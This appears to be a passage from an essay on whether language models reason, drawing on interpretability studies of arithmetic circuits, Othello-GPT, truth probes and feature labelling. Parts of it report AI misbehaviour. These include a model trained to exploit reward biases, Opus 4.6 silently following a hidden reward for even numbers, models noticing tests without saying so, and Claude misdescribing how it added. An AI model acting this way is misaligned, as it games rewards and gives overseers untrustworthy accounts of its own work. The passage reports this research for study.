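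Arithmetic is a good example of weak equivalence without strong equivalence. Pylyshyn notes in *What is Cognitive Science?* that computers routinely do sums with binary numbers and special-purpose operations, not in the way schools teach. He also lists questions about an ordinary calculator that need answers at different levels. Faint printing has a physical explanation. If the calculator is unusually fast at finding the logarithm of 1, its method explains why, and perhaps the designers stored that answer in advance. If the last digit is sometimes off by one, the explanation is the number of digits the calculator can hold.

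Strong equivalence raises the problem of how finely to describe a process. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, takes up a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied people thinking aloud as they solved problems, that a description is superficial if one of its "steps" contains further problem-solving. Pylyshyn's rule is that a step counts as basic only if no other representational states occur inside it. Finding an intermediate state shows that a process has parts, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it has none, since a better experiment might reveal one.

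People thinking aloud can supply such evidence, though Pylyshyn warns that they skip states and sometimes offer rationalisations afterwards. Psychologists also use response times, assuming that more steps take longer. That measure doesn't work for a single forward pass, which goes through the same layers for an easy sum as for a hard one. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that cognitive scientists can't use any of the evidence available to them to decide between computational models of the mind unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. If so, psychologists have to study the brain as well. Language model researchers have an easier job because they can read and edit the whole network.

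But requiring the same states and rules throughout may be too strict. Two people can both work out 36 + 59 from tens and units, one starting with the tens and the other with the units. In *Explanation in Computational Psychology* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a level of description between Marr's top two, which he called level 1.5. A description at this level specifies what information a system draws on to compute a function, but not how the system uses it. The two people match at level 1.5 even though their algorithms differ. Someone who has memorised the answer differs from both, because she draws on one stored fact about 36 and 59, while they draw on facts about digits and place values. Evans's speakers with a hundred axioms differ in the same way from those with twenty.

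### Task or procedure?

In benchmarks, "reasoning" often means a kind of task, such as logic puzzles or mathematics problems. On that usage, any system that gets the answers right has reasoned, including Block's lookup machine, regardless of what happens inside it.

If "reasoning" names a procedure instead, Marr's own example is a difficult case. The child and the cash register carry digits in the same way, but few people would say that the register reasons about the bill. Someone who thinks reasoning requires only linked steps can say that it does, in a very small way. Anyone else has to find something other than carrying that the child has and the register lacks. One plausible difference is that the child can connect the sum with other things she knows. She might notice, for example, that a total smaller than one of the prices must be wrong. Making that connection is also a procedure, but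 a much wider one than addition.

A description of the steps also leaves out whether they are correct. Pylyshyn describes the BUGGY project, in which researchers used many detailed rules to explain children's apparently careless subtraction errors. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will work out 62 − 38 as 36 instead of 24. She consistently follows a procedure with intermediate steps, but the procedure is wrong because of what subtraction is, and that belongs to Marr's top level.

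Reasoning seems to require both a procedure that derives its results and steps that meet, reasonably well, a standard set by the problem. Level 1.5 is a good place to look for it, because a description at that level distinguishes deriving an answer from retrieving one without requiring a machine to take its steps in the human order. The physical level matters only indirectly, by making some algorithms easier to run than others.

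### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. In this kind of addition, totals wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. There are 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them without giving it the rule.

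*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts how the network soon got every training example right but did badly on the unseen pairs, as it would if it had memorised the training examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden late improvement grokking. It happened only when the training also penalised large weights, which discourages the network from keeping a large set of memorised answers.

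The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It places a number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and k is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and it combines two numbers with the formulas for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

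For 55 + 71 with k = 1, each unit is about 3.186 degrees. This puts 55 at 175.2 degrees, with cosine −0.997 and sine 0.083, and 71 at 226.2 degrees, with cosine −0.692 and sine −0.722. The first formula gives 0.690 + 0.060 = 0.750, and the second gives −0.057 + 0.720, or about 0.662. The point with those coordinates is at 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. The network never has to divide by 113, because angles that differ by a full turn correspond to the same point.

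To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct. But on this one circle, the wrong answers 12 and 14 score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles with different values of k. With a second circle at k = 40, the combined score of 13 would be 2, while 12 and 14 would score only 0.39. The highest-scoring wrong answers would then be 10 and 16, at 1.91, and more circles would lower their scores too. The network that Beckmann and Queloz describe used five circles.

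The researchers tested this account by switching off parts of the network at different points in training. They removed the rotation circuit to measure how well memorisation did alone, and removed everything else to measure the circuit alone. The network first memorised answers, then built the circuit while those answers were still in place, and then removed them. Accuracy on new pairs became perfect in the last phase. So for a while the network contained a general method for addition that was barely visible in its answers to new sums.

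This is strong evidence that the network derives its answers. It uses facts about angles that hold for every pair, and the formulas guarantee that the steps are valid. As with the cash register, it is less clear whether to call that reasoning, because the network can't do anything with a sum except output it, and nobody could give it a new premise.

### A second method for the same sums

Networks with almost the same design, trained on the same task, can learn different procedures. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method described above the Clock and describe another, the Pizza, which some of their networks used instead. Small changes in the settings or the random starting weights could determine which method a network learned. Some networks ran both in parallel, and others learned more complicated procedures.

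The Pizza also places numbers on circles, but it averages the two points where the Clock adds their angles. The midpoint between the points for a and b has these coordinates:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

For 55 and 71 with k = 1, the midpoint lies at 200.7 degrees, 0.90 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 401.4 degrees, or 41.4, so the answer is again 13. The midpoint of 0 and 13 is at 20.7 degrees, in exactly the opposite direction from the centre. For each answer, the midpoints of all its pairs lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices like a pizza.

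The Pizza works poorly when two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. For 0 and 56, the midpoint is only 0.014 of the radius from the centre, where all the slices meet, so a network using the Pizza has to rely on other circles for that sum. The distance between the two numbers doesn't affect the Clock. Marr expected different algorithms to differ in this way, and Zhong and colleagues used the difference as one of their tests, checking whether a network's confidence in the right answer varied with a − b.

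The two kinds of network are weakly equivalent when both have fully learned the task, but they aren't strongly equivalent. At level 1.5 they look much more alike, since both use the fact that the numbers form a cycle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that the two are versions of one abstract algorithm, which narrows down the answer by combining approximate information about remainders. The disagreement is partly about how detailed the description should be. The coarser description is enough to decide whether a network derives its answers or looks them up, but predicting which sums will be hard for it requires the finer one.

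Both methods also come from tiny networks that do only arithmetic. A language model learns arithmetic from text as a small part of its training, and there is no reason for that training to remove every shortcut that helps.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's circuit tracing team studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. In Beckmann and Queloz's summary of the result for 36 + 59, one path estimated the answer at about 92, another computed the final digit as 5 because 6 and 9 make 15, and a third narrowed the last two digits to 95. The model combined these paths to get 95, rather than adding the units, carrying and then adding the tens.

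Together the paths can add exactly, though none of them is a method of addition on its own. If the last digit is right and the estimate of the total is off by less than 5, the true total is the number nearest the estimate that ends in that digit, because numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. For example, an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95, since 85 is further away. In Claude's case, the estimate contains the information that a child would carry from one column to the next.

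Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the textbook method, but nothing in the circuit matched it. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text people wrote, but separately learned to do arithmetic internally because training to predict text rewarded correct answers.

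The mismatch counts against using a model's account of itself as evidence of its procedure. Pylyshyn's warning about people who think aloud applies even more strongly here. A person who says "carry the one" has usually at least learned to carry, but the model produced its answer in one forward pass and its explanation in later ones, and nothing in the training required them to agree. The mismatch doesn't show that the model didn't reason, though, because a model can misdescribe a sound derivation, just as it can accurately describe a lookup.

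There is some evidence that these paths are not limited to one kind of prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were also active in quite different texts, including a reference list where the model had to predict a journal volume's publication year without being given an explicit addition problem. Using one internal operation for several purposes is the sort of thing the third condition requires, although the operation itself, from 6 and 9 to a final 5, looks like a memorised entry in an addition table, which people memorise too.

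### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues gave a less favorable account of similar findings. They asked whether four openly available models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, do arithmetic with a general algorithm or by remembering training examples. They concluded that the models do neither, and instead use a "bag of heuristics", a set of rules that each work on a limited range of inputs.

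The researchers used interventions to find the parts of each model that matter for short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems. Attention brings the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP neurons in the middle and later layers then produce the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

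The researchers could match roughly nine in ten of these important neurons to a simple pattern. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between about 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a more likely answer. Others respond when a number falls within a certain range, when it leaves a particular remainder, or when its digits fit a template. Many neurons each contribute weakly to the answer to 226 − 68, and their combined effect makes 158 more likely than any other number.

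To check that the model relies on these patterns, the researchers switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a given problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. They also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training. The heuristics built up gradually and accounted for most of its accuracy from early on, with no late switch to a compact general method like the one in the modular addition network.

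The evidence for the neurons' roles is good, but the title overstates the conclusion. Collecting constraints on an answer and choosing the number that best fits them is an algorithm in Marr's sense, because it represents numbers by their size and remainders and has a definite way of combining the two. The study shows that these models don't use the school algorithm or another neat sequence of steps in its place.

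Later work suggests that the heuristics are more organised than they first appeared. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three models, two of which were also in the heuristics study. They found that the models represent a number roughly as a point on a helix, with a straight component for its size and circular components that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models appear to add by manipulating these helices as the Clock algorithm does. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar division in 2024, in which slowly varying components estimate the size of a sum and quickly varying ones determine its remainders. A neuron that responds to even totals might be described as a separate heuristic in one study and as part of a rotation in another.

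The studies don't fully agree, because the helix explains only part of what the models' neurons do. But they suggest that the neurons' separate rules are parts of a common scheme. The better description is the one that predicts the models' errors, which again raises the question of range.

### Can a bundle of shortcuts amount to reasoning?

The argument against calling these shortcuts reasoning is that reasoning must work on new problems, and the shortcuts fail when numbers fall outside the range that training covered. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help a model add forty-digit numbers, which a child who has learned to carry can do with enough paper.

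The estimate in the two-path method for 36 + 59 would cause trouble with longer numbers. The last-digit path works for any length, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers. But even if a model gets the last two digits exactly right, its estimate must be less than 50 off to give the right sum. That is easy for a sum near 200, but for one near 100 million it requires an accuracy of about one part in two million. A model that relied on these paths alone should tend to get the first and last digits of a long sum right and make its mistakes in the middle. Someone who uses the school method and loses track of a carry makes different errors.

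Every physical system has a limited range, however, and the cash register runs out of digits too. The important difference is why a system fails. The register fails for lack of space, and the same algorithm would succeed with more of it, whereas more space doesn't help a heuristic whose rule no longer applies. A language model's closest equivalent to extra space is a chain of thought. If the model can write out a long addition column by column, each column needs only the small sums that its shortcuts handle well. The model and its writing together may then follow a general method, although the shortcuts alone still don't.

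Defenders of the models reply that people combine shortcuts too. Someone adding 36 and 59 in her head may well think "about 95, and it ends in a 5". The BUGGY research suggests that children who seem to be doing subtraction are often using a collection of local rules, some of them wrong. A standard that disqualifies models from counting as reasoners because they combine such rules would also disqualify many people.

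Beckmann and Queloz accept the premise of this reply but answer that people can also notice that a shortcut is misleading, override it, and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. They regard this drive towards a few unifying principles as a mark of mature understanding, and find little sign of it in language models, whose mechanisms mostly run in parallel without central control.

That demand is reasonable for a thinker but too strong as a condition on each piece of reasoning. Someone who adds two prices by a sound combination of shortcuts has worked out the total even if she never reflects on the method. A better test of a bundle of shortcuts is whether they jointly track what makes the answer right. The estimate and the last digit do so within their range, because together they determine the sum. A bundle of cues such as "sums in textbooks often come to round numbers" would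 not, even if it scored well on textbook sums.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz place these cases in a larger scheme. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects and what internal structure it uses to do so.

| Tier | What the model connects | Internal basis | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions or appearances of one thing | A feature | Mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and pictures of it |
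| State of the world | Things and the facts about them | Links between features, which may change as the text goes on | The state of the board in a game of Othello |
| Principled | Many facts under one rule | A compact circuit | Addition modulo 113 |

The middle tier includes both fixed facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and situations that change. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. Probes could recover the contents of every square from its internal activity, and when researchers edited that activity to represent a different board, the model chose moves that were legal on that board but not on the real one. Near the end of a game, though, it seemed to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simple rules of thumb take less computation when few moves remain.

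Modular addition is their main example of the top tier. They argue that the rotation circuit meets most of the conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. It rests on facts about geometry, brings thousands of sums under one principle, and gives right answers to sums not in the training data. They call this understanding crystallised, because training fixes the circuit and the network can't work out a new principle for a new kind of problem.

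One objection is that the adding circuit in a pocket calculator meets the same conditions, and hardly anyone thinks a calculator understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network, unlike the calculator, found its principle by compressing examples. But this difference in origin doesn't affect what the circuit does when someone enters 55 and 71, so it matters more for whether the network learned something than for whether it is reasoning at that moment. The tiers measure how well a model has organised what it knows, while reasoning also requires the model to use that organisation, step by step, to reach a conclusion.

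### Several mechanisms at once

Even if a model has a principled circuit, other mechanisms may contribute to the same answer. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" and compare its output to the verdict of an enormous committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and seldom consult each other. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", two paths contribute to the answer. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely, without using any knowledge of Jordan. The other uses what the model knows about him to make basketball in particular more likely.

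So reasoning and pattern completion can both contribute to a single answer. Even when a model contains the right circuit, a simpler mechanism may override it on some inputs, as happens when a model accepts an invalid syllogism because the conclusion is believable. Finding the circuit therefore shows that the model can derive an answer of that type. To show that it did so in a particular case, researchers have to measure how much each mechanism contributed to that answer.

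Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the mechanisms across a whole model by measuring how sharply its errors rise, on average over many inputs, when a given part of its weights changes slightly. Errors rise sharply for parts that many inputs use and barely rise for parts that only a few use. According to Beckmann and Queloz, removing the rarely used parts suppressed the model's recitation of memorised passages and recall of facts, but left its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a supplied text largely intact.

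Arithmetic, however, got worse along with factual recall. Merullo and colleagues took this as a sign that arithmetic depends more on specialised parts of the weights than on general-purpose ones. That fits the view that arithmetic uses many narrow rules, but it doesn't settle whether those rules amount to a method. Even a perfect rotation circuit inside a large language model would be inactive on most text, so the same cut might remove it too.

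## Does a feature that looks like a concept show that the model uses that concept?

The rotation circuit for addition modulo 113 is unusually easy to check because trigonometric formulas give what each part should compute for every pair of numbers. A "spider" feature has no such formula, so someone has to look at when it is active and decide what it stands for. Much of the evidence that language models reason depends on such decisions.

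### How a feature gets its name

A sparse autoencoder's features are numbered but unlabeled, so researchers label each one by looking for what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common. Because there may be millions of features, they often have another language model read the passages and write a short label.

Suppose the passages that most strongly activate a feature are about tarantulas, cobwebs and *Charlotte's Web*. The label "spiders" fits them, but so do "arachnids" and "the words 'spider' and 'web'". These labels differ on whether the feature should respond to scorpions and web pages, so passages that mention neither can't show which label is right. These passages also show only the feature's strongest activity. It may be weakly active on many other things, and weak but frequent activity can affect the model's answers too. Even a correct label of this kind describes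 only what activates the feature, not what the feature does to later layers.

People can also miss what a set of examples has in common. Researchers' standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things came from a network that classifies pictures, where cats' faces activated the neuron and so did car fronts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, make 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

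Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers could label the network's own neurons instead of the features of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that only approximates the first. That would remove one source of error, but researchers could still give an easily labelled neuron the wrong label.

In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. An automated labelling system rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. This is probably because even a random network passes on information about which tokens it received, so a feature can respond neatly to a word without the network having learned anything about it.

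### Present, represented or used

Calling a feature "spider" can mean that its activity contains information about spiders, so someone with the right tools could tell from it whether a passage is about them. It can also mean that the activity represents spiders as such, in a form the rest of the network can readily read. Or it can mean that the model uses this representation to produce its answer.

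A model's internal states can easily contain information about a concept. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, trace this notion to the philosopher Fred Dretske's idea of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. On Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make it more probable. By either standard, a question about "the animal that spins webs" carries information about spiders before the model has done anything, and so does any layer that preserves the question.

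A representation can be wrong, which is one way to tell it from mere information. On Dretske's strict definition, a state can't carry the information that there is a fire when there isn't one. But on his account, a state represents whatever it carried information about by the end of the learning period, so it can later be wrong by occurring when that thing is absent. In a language model, a "spider" state could be active by mistake in a passage about crabs, and the mistake should then show up in what the model writes about them.

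That last part depends on use, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss as causal efficacy, a condition they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. They argue that language models meet this condition, the information condition and three others, including that the structure of the representations mirrors the structure of what they represent. This is a good case that models represent some things, but researchers still have to show separately for each feature that it represents the concept in its label.

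### The Othello board

Othello helps separate the three claims because anyone can work out the correct board from the moves. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of the player's own colour, so a disc can change colour many times after it is placed.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". Othello has far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them all. They used probes to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or blank, and Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

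Because the moves determine the board, a powerful enough probe could in principle work out the board from the moves alone. Li and colleagues got their low error rate with nonlinear probes, which can do some computing of their own. Linear probes, which only compare a weighted sum of the model's numbers with a threshold, were wrong more than 20% of the time. So it was unclear how much of the board the model had worked out and how much the nonlinear probes had worked out.

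Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked very well after all if the probes classified each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of as black or white. This makes sense for a model that predicts both players' moves, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when it is stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

A little algebra shows why the coding matters so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. Suppose the model's activity contains m and t separately. A linear probe for colour computes am + bt + c, with fixed numbers a, b and c, and should give a positive result for black. It is then right about both kinds of black disc only if

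a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0,

which add up to c > 0. It is right about both kinds of white disc only if

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0,

which add up to c < 0. No linear probe can satisfy all four, although multiplying m by t would give the colour every time. In this simplified model, information about colour is present, but the model represents ownership.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, use the two codings to warn that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. A researcher who assumed the model tracked colour and used only linear probes would have misread more than a fifth of the squares, and might have concluded that the model had no accurate representation of the board. With nonlinear probes, the same researcher would have found the board but described it in terms the model doesn't use.

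Probes alone could not show that the model uses its internal representation of the board. The evidence came from the editing experiment, in which researchers changed that representation so that it no longer matched the game, and the model made moves that were legal on the edited board. Some of the edited boards could not arise from any legal sequence of moves, so the model can't have been recalling a similar game from its training.

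Later disputes are mostly about how the model works out the board state. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the model uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than one compact procedure. The model also relies less on its board state near the end of a game, which limits the conclusion. Despite both findings, the edits still show that the board state affects the moves where the researchers tested it. Friedman and Duede add that some of the main results generalise, citing 2025 work by Yuan and Søgaard.

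### Directions for truth

Inferring something from premises usually involves taking statements to be true, which isn't the same as representing a board. The Othello probes read the contents of squares, though Friedman and Duede treat them as early evidence that models mark statements as true or false. A marker for truth would have to work for statements on any subject.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Friedman and Duede set them out as follows:

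- Accuracy: the states should be true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: they should fit together, so that the system doesn't treat a statement and its negation as both true.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state should do this job across different subjects.
- Use: the states should typically help to produce the system's output.

To look for such states, researchers record a model's activity on statements they have labelled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" (true) and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (false). They then train a linear probe on the recordings to give each statement a score. The probe's weights define a direction in the activity, which researchers may call a truth direction if the probe works on new statements.

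In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published prominent results of this kind from a probe trained on affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that the probe's success did not carry over to sentences containing "not". The probe had not found a general marker of truth, and it failed on both accuracy and coherence.

Bürger and colleagues later concluded that models have two relevant directions, a general one and a reversing one. Activity along both depends on whether a statement is true, but activity along the reversing direction flips when the statement is negated. This would explain how a probe could do well on affirmative sentences and badly on the rest. The table uses invented numbers in which the reversing direction is twice as strong as the general one. A probe trained only on the two affirmative sentences learns a weight of 1 for the general direction and 2 for the reversing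 direction, in line with their strengths.

| Statement | True? | Activity (general, reversing) | Score from affirmative-only probe | Score from general direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China is bigger than the Vatican | Yes | (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 |
| Russia is smaller than Hungary | No | (−1, −2) | −1 − 4 = −5 | −1 |
| Russia is not smaller than Hungary | Yes | (1, −2) | 1 − 4 = −3 | 1 |
| China is not bigger than the Vatican | No | (−1, 2) | −1 + 4 = 3 | −1 |

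With these numbers, the affirmative-only probe is right about every affirmative sentence and wrong about every negated one. If the training data also included negated sentences, the reversing direction would no longer help predict truth, and only the general direction would. Bürger and colleagues report that the general direction also works for statements on subjects that weren't in the training data, which is the kind of generalization uniformity requires.

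Marks and Tegmark (2024) had also argued that large enough models represent truth linearly. The directions they found carried over between sets of statements, and by intervening on the activity they could make a model treat a false statement as true or the reverse. This is some evidence that models use these directions, but Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on use unclear. Changing a model's verdict on a statement is also very different from changing what it does with that statement. If a model relied on the direction, moving "spiders have eight legs" to the false side should also stop it from concluding that two spiders have sixteen legs.

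Friedman and Duede point out that the direction a probe finds might represent expert acceptance or popularity instead of truth, because in most sets of simple statements, the true ones are also the ones that experts accept or people commonly repeat. To tell truth from popularity, researchers would need statements that are popular but false, such as that the colour red enrages bulls. Even then, a probe that scores this statement as true might be detecting its popularity, or it might be correctly detecting what the model represents as true, since the model may have learned the popular error.

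### Features for reasoning

Some researchers have looked for features that represent reasoning by comparing each feature's activity on text that contains step-by-step working with its activity on other text. They treat the features with the largest differences as reasoning features. But step-by-step working also uses words like "wait", "but" and "let" more often, so a feature that only detects "wait" could show a large difference.

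Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how common this is in six openly available models. They took 64-token passages from two collections of written reasoning and from general web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection, they kept the 100 features whose peak activity differed most between the reasoning passages and the web text. They then inserted into the web text a few of the words or short phrases that most activated each feature. In one version, they added three tokens.

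In each combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. That range counts increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations and uses each feature's largest response to any of several ways of inserting the words. In the three models in the main results, 23% to 66% of the features showed large increases, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. So a handful of words strongly activated many supposed reasoning features, though not the great majority.

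The researchers put 248 of the features that passed this test through a harder one. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examined what activated each feature and guessed what pattern it detected. It then wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and reworded passages of real reasoning to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. Non-reasoning text counted against the feature if it produced more than half the peak activity seen on the original passages, and a reworded passage counted against it if activity stayed below a twentieth of that peak. The system had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

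None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the system rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal style of "We are given".

Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders may be prone to picking out such cues, because training penalises a feature for being active. Suppose "wait" contributes 1 unit of activity in a single direction. The rest of the reasoning has the same total strength but varies from passage to passage across 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each (the squares of a hundred values of 0.1 add up to 1). In a simple version of the method, the penalty might subtract 0.3 from the size of every value and set anything smaller to zero. The cue would keep 0.7, while the other hundred values would usually all become zero. Real autoencoders are more complicated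 than this model, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, so it gives a reason to expect the bias but doesn't measure it.

The result of zero out of 248 is striking, but ten attempts at a counterexample might turn up an exception to almost any label. Running the same procedure on features whose labels nobody disputes, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would show how strict the test is. Gemini also helped judge the counterexamples it had written.

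The study is most useful as a warning about the contrastive method. It provides much less evidence about whether these models reason, because the model was given passages of written reasoning to read. A model can read someone else's reasoning without reasoning itself. It can also answer the spider question through an unwritten step, with no word like "therefore" in the text. If that process is reasoning, it lies in how the model gets from "spider" to "eight legs", and there may be no separate feature that is active whenever this happens. Ma and colleagues similarly allow that information relevant to reasoning could be spread over many features.

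They also strengthened three of the top features in one model by adding twice each feature's maximum activity. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. These features clearly affected the output, but the drop doesn't show that the model normally reasons with them, because adding that much activity could disrupt many other things.

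### Sentences written from internal activity

A natural language autoencoder removes the need to label features one at a time, because it describes the activity in sentences. Its first network, the verbaliser, writes up to about 500 tokens about the list of numbers at a single token position, and its second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the list from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce the squared difference between the two lists, and report the result as

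1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the original activity).

Always guessing the average list would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The tools built for Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

That goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the score rose. The researchers therefore first train the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to read a passage and identify what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. This stage alone brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the summaries' style persists through later training. So when a description reads like a report of someone's thoughts, that is partly because the researchers asked for that kind of text.

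The descriptions contain real information. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly, so the two networks aren't relying on a private code. But many specific statements in them are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the text never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than details, and statements that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training.

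Researchers can catch these errors by comparing the description with the text the model was reading, but they can't check a statement about what the model suspects or intends this way. Anthropic's summary for the public, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that a model's activations "encode Claude's thoughts", but the research paper warns that the verbaliser could make inferences of its own and describe structure that isn't there.

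A description can score well on reconstruction even if the verbaliser inferred part of it. Suppose the activity contains only "spins webs", and the verbaliser infers "spider". The reconstructor began as a copy of part of the same model, so it may well associate "spider" with webs and produce nearly the right numbers. The description would then earn a high score even though the model itself never made that inference. A sentence from this tool is therefore evidence that related information is present, but weaker evidence that the model represents it in those terms. Other methods are needed to test whether the model uses it.

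One of the paper's cases shows the problem. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, and then to exploit the biases the study supposedly found. Some of the tool's descriptions named the study, although the text used to train the tool never mentioned it. This helped an automated auditor find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. But the verbaliser started as a copy of that model, so the name might have come from what the copy had already learned rather than from the activity being described. Tools trained at a later layer did not mention the underlying bias in the same terms, which suggests that the activity at the chosen layer mattered too.

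The best examples in the paper combine the descriptions with other evidence. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculating tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph then showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was processing the problem, and that it attended more to this earlier answer than to the tool's. The descriptions suggested where to look, and the graph supports the claim that the model used its earlier answer.

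Researchers can also edit a description and turn the change back into activity. In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description, rebuilt the activity from both versions and added the difference to the model's activity at one token. This produced odd answers more often than a random change of the same kind did. This is fairly good evidence that the model was using something about the reward, because the edit didn't specify a number to produce. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

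Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed when they should. Mentions of evaluation were more common on test material than in ordinary use, and tended to become rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. In 10 of 16 evaluations, such mentions appeared in the descriptions for more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote down any suspicion. The researchers use these figures to compare situations, not to measure how strongly a model suspects anything.

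In the December 2026 update on the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey writes that the team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. The update describes a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy methods of monitoring internal activity. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

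A monitor that is often wrong can still be useful, as long as someone investigates what it flags. Claiming that a model used "spider" as an intermediate step in reaching "eight" requires stronger evidence. At present, that means changing the internal state that appears to represent "spider" and checking whether the answer changes.

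## What must an intervention show before an internal state counts as a step?

A changed answer alone is weak evidence that a model used "spider" as a step, because almost any large change to a network alters what it writes. Biologists face a similar problem when they cut, stimulate and record from parts of an animal to find out which ones produce a behaviour. Much of what philosophers have written about how those experiments work also applies to networks.

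### Parts of a mechanism

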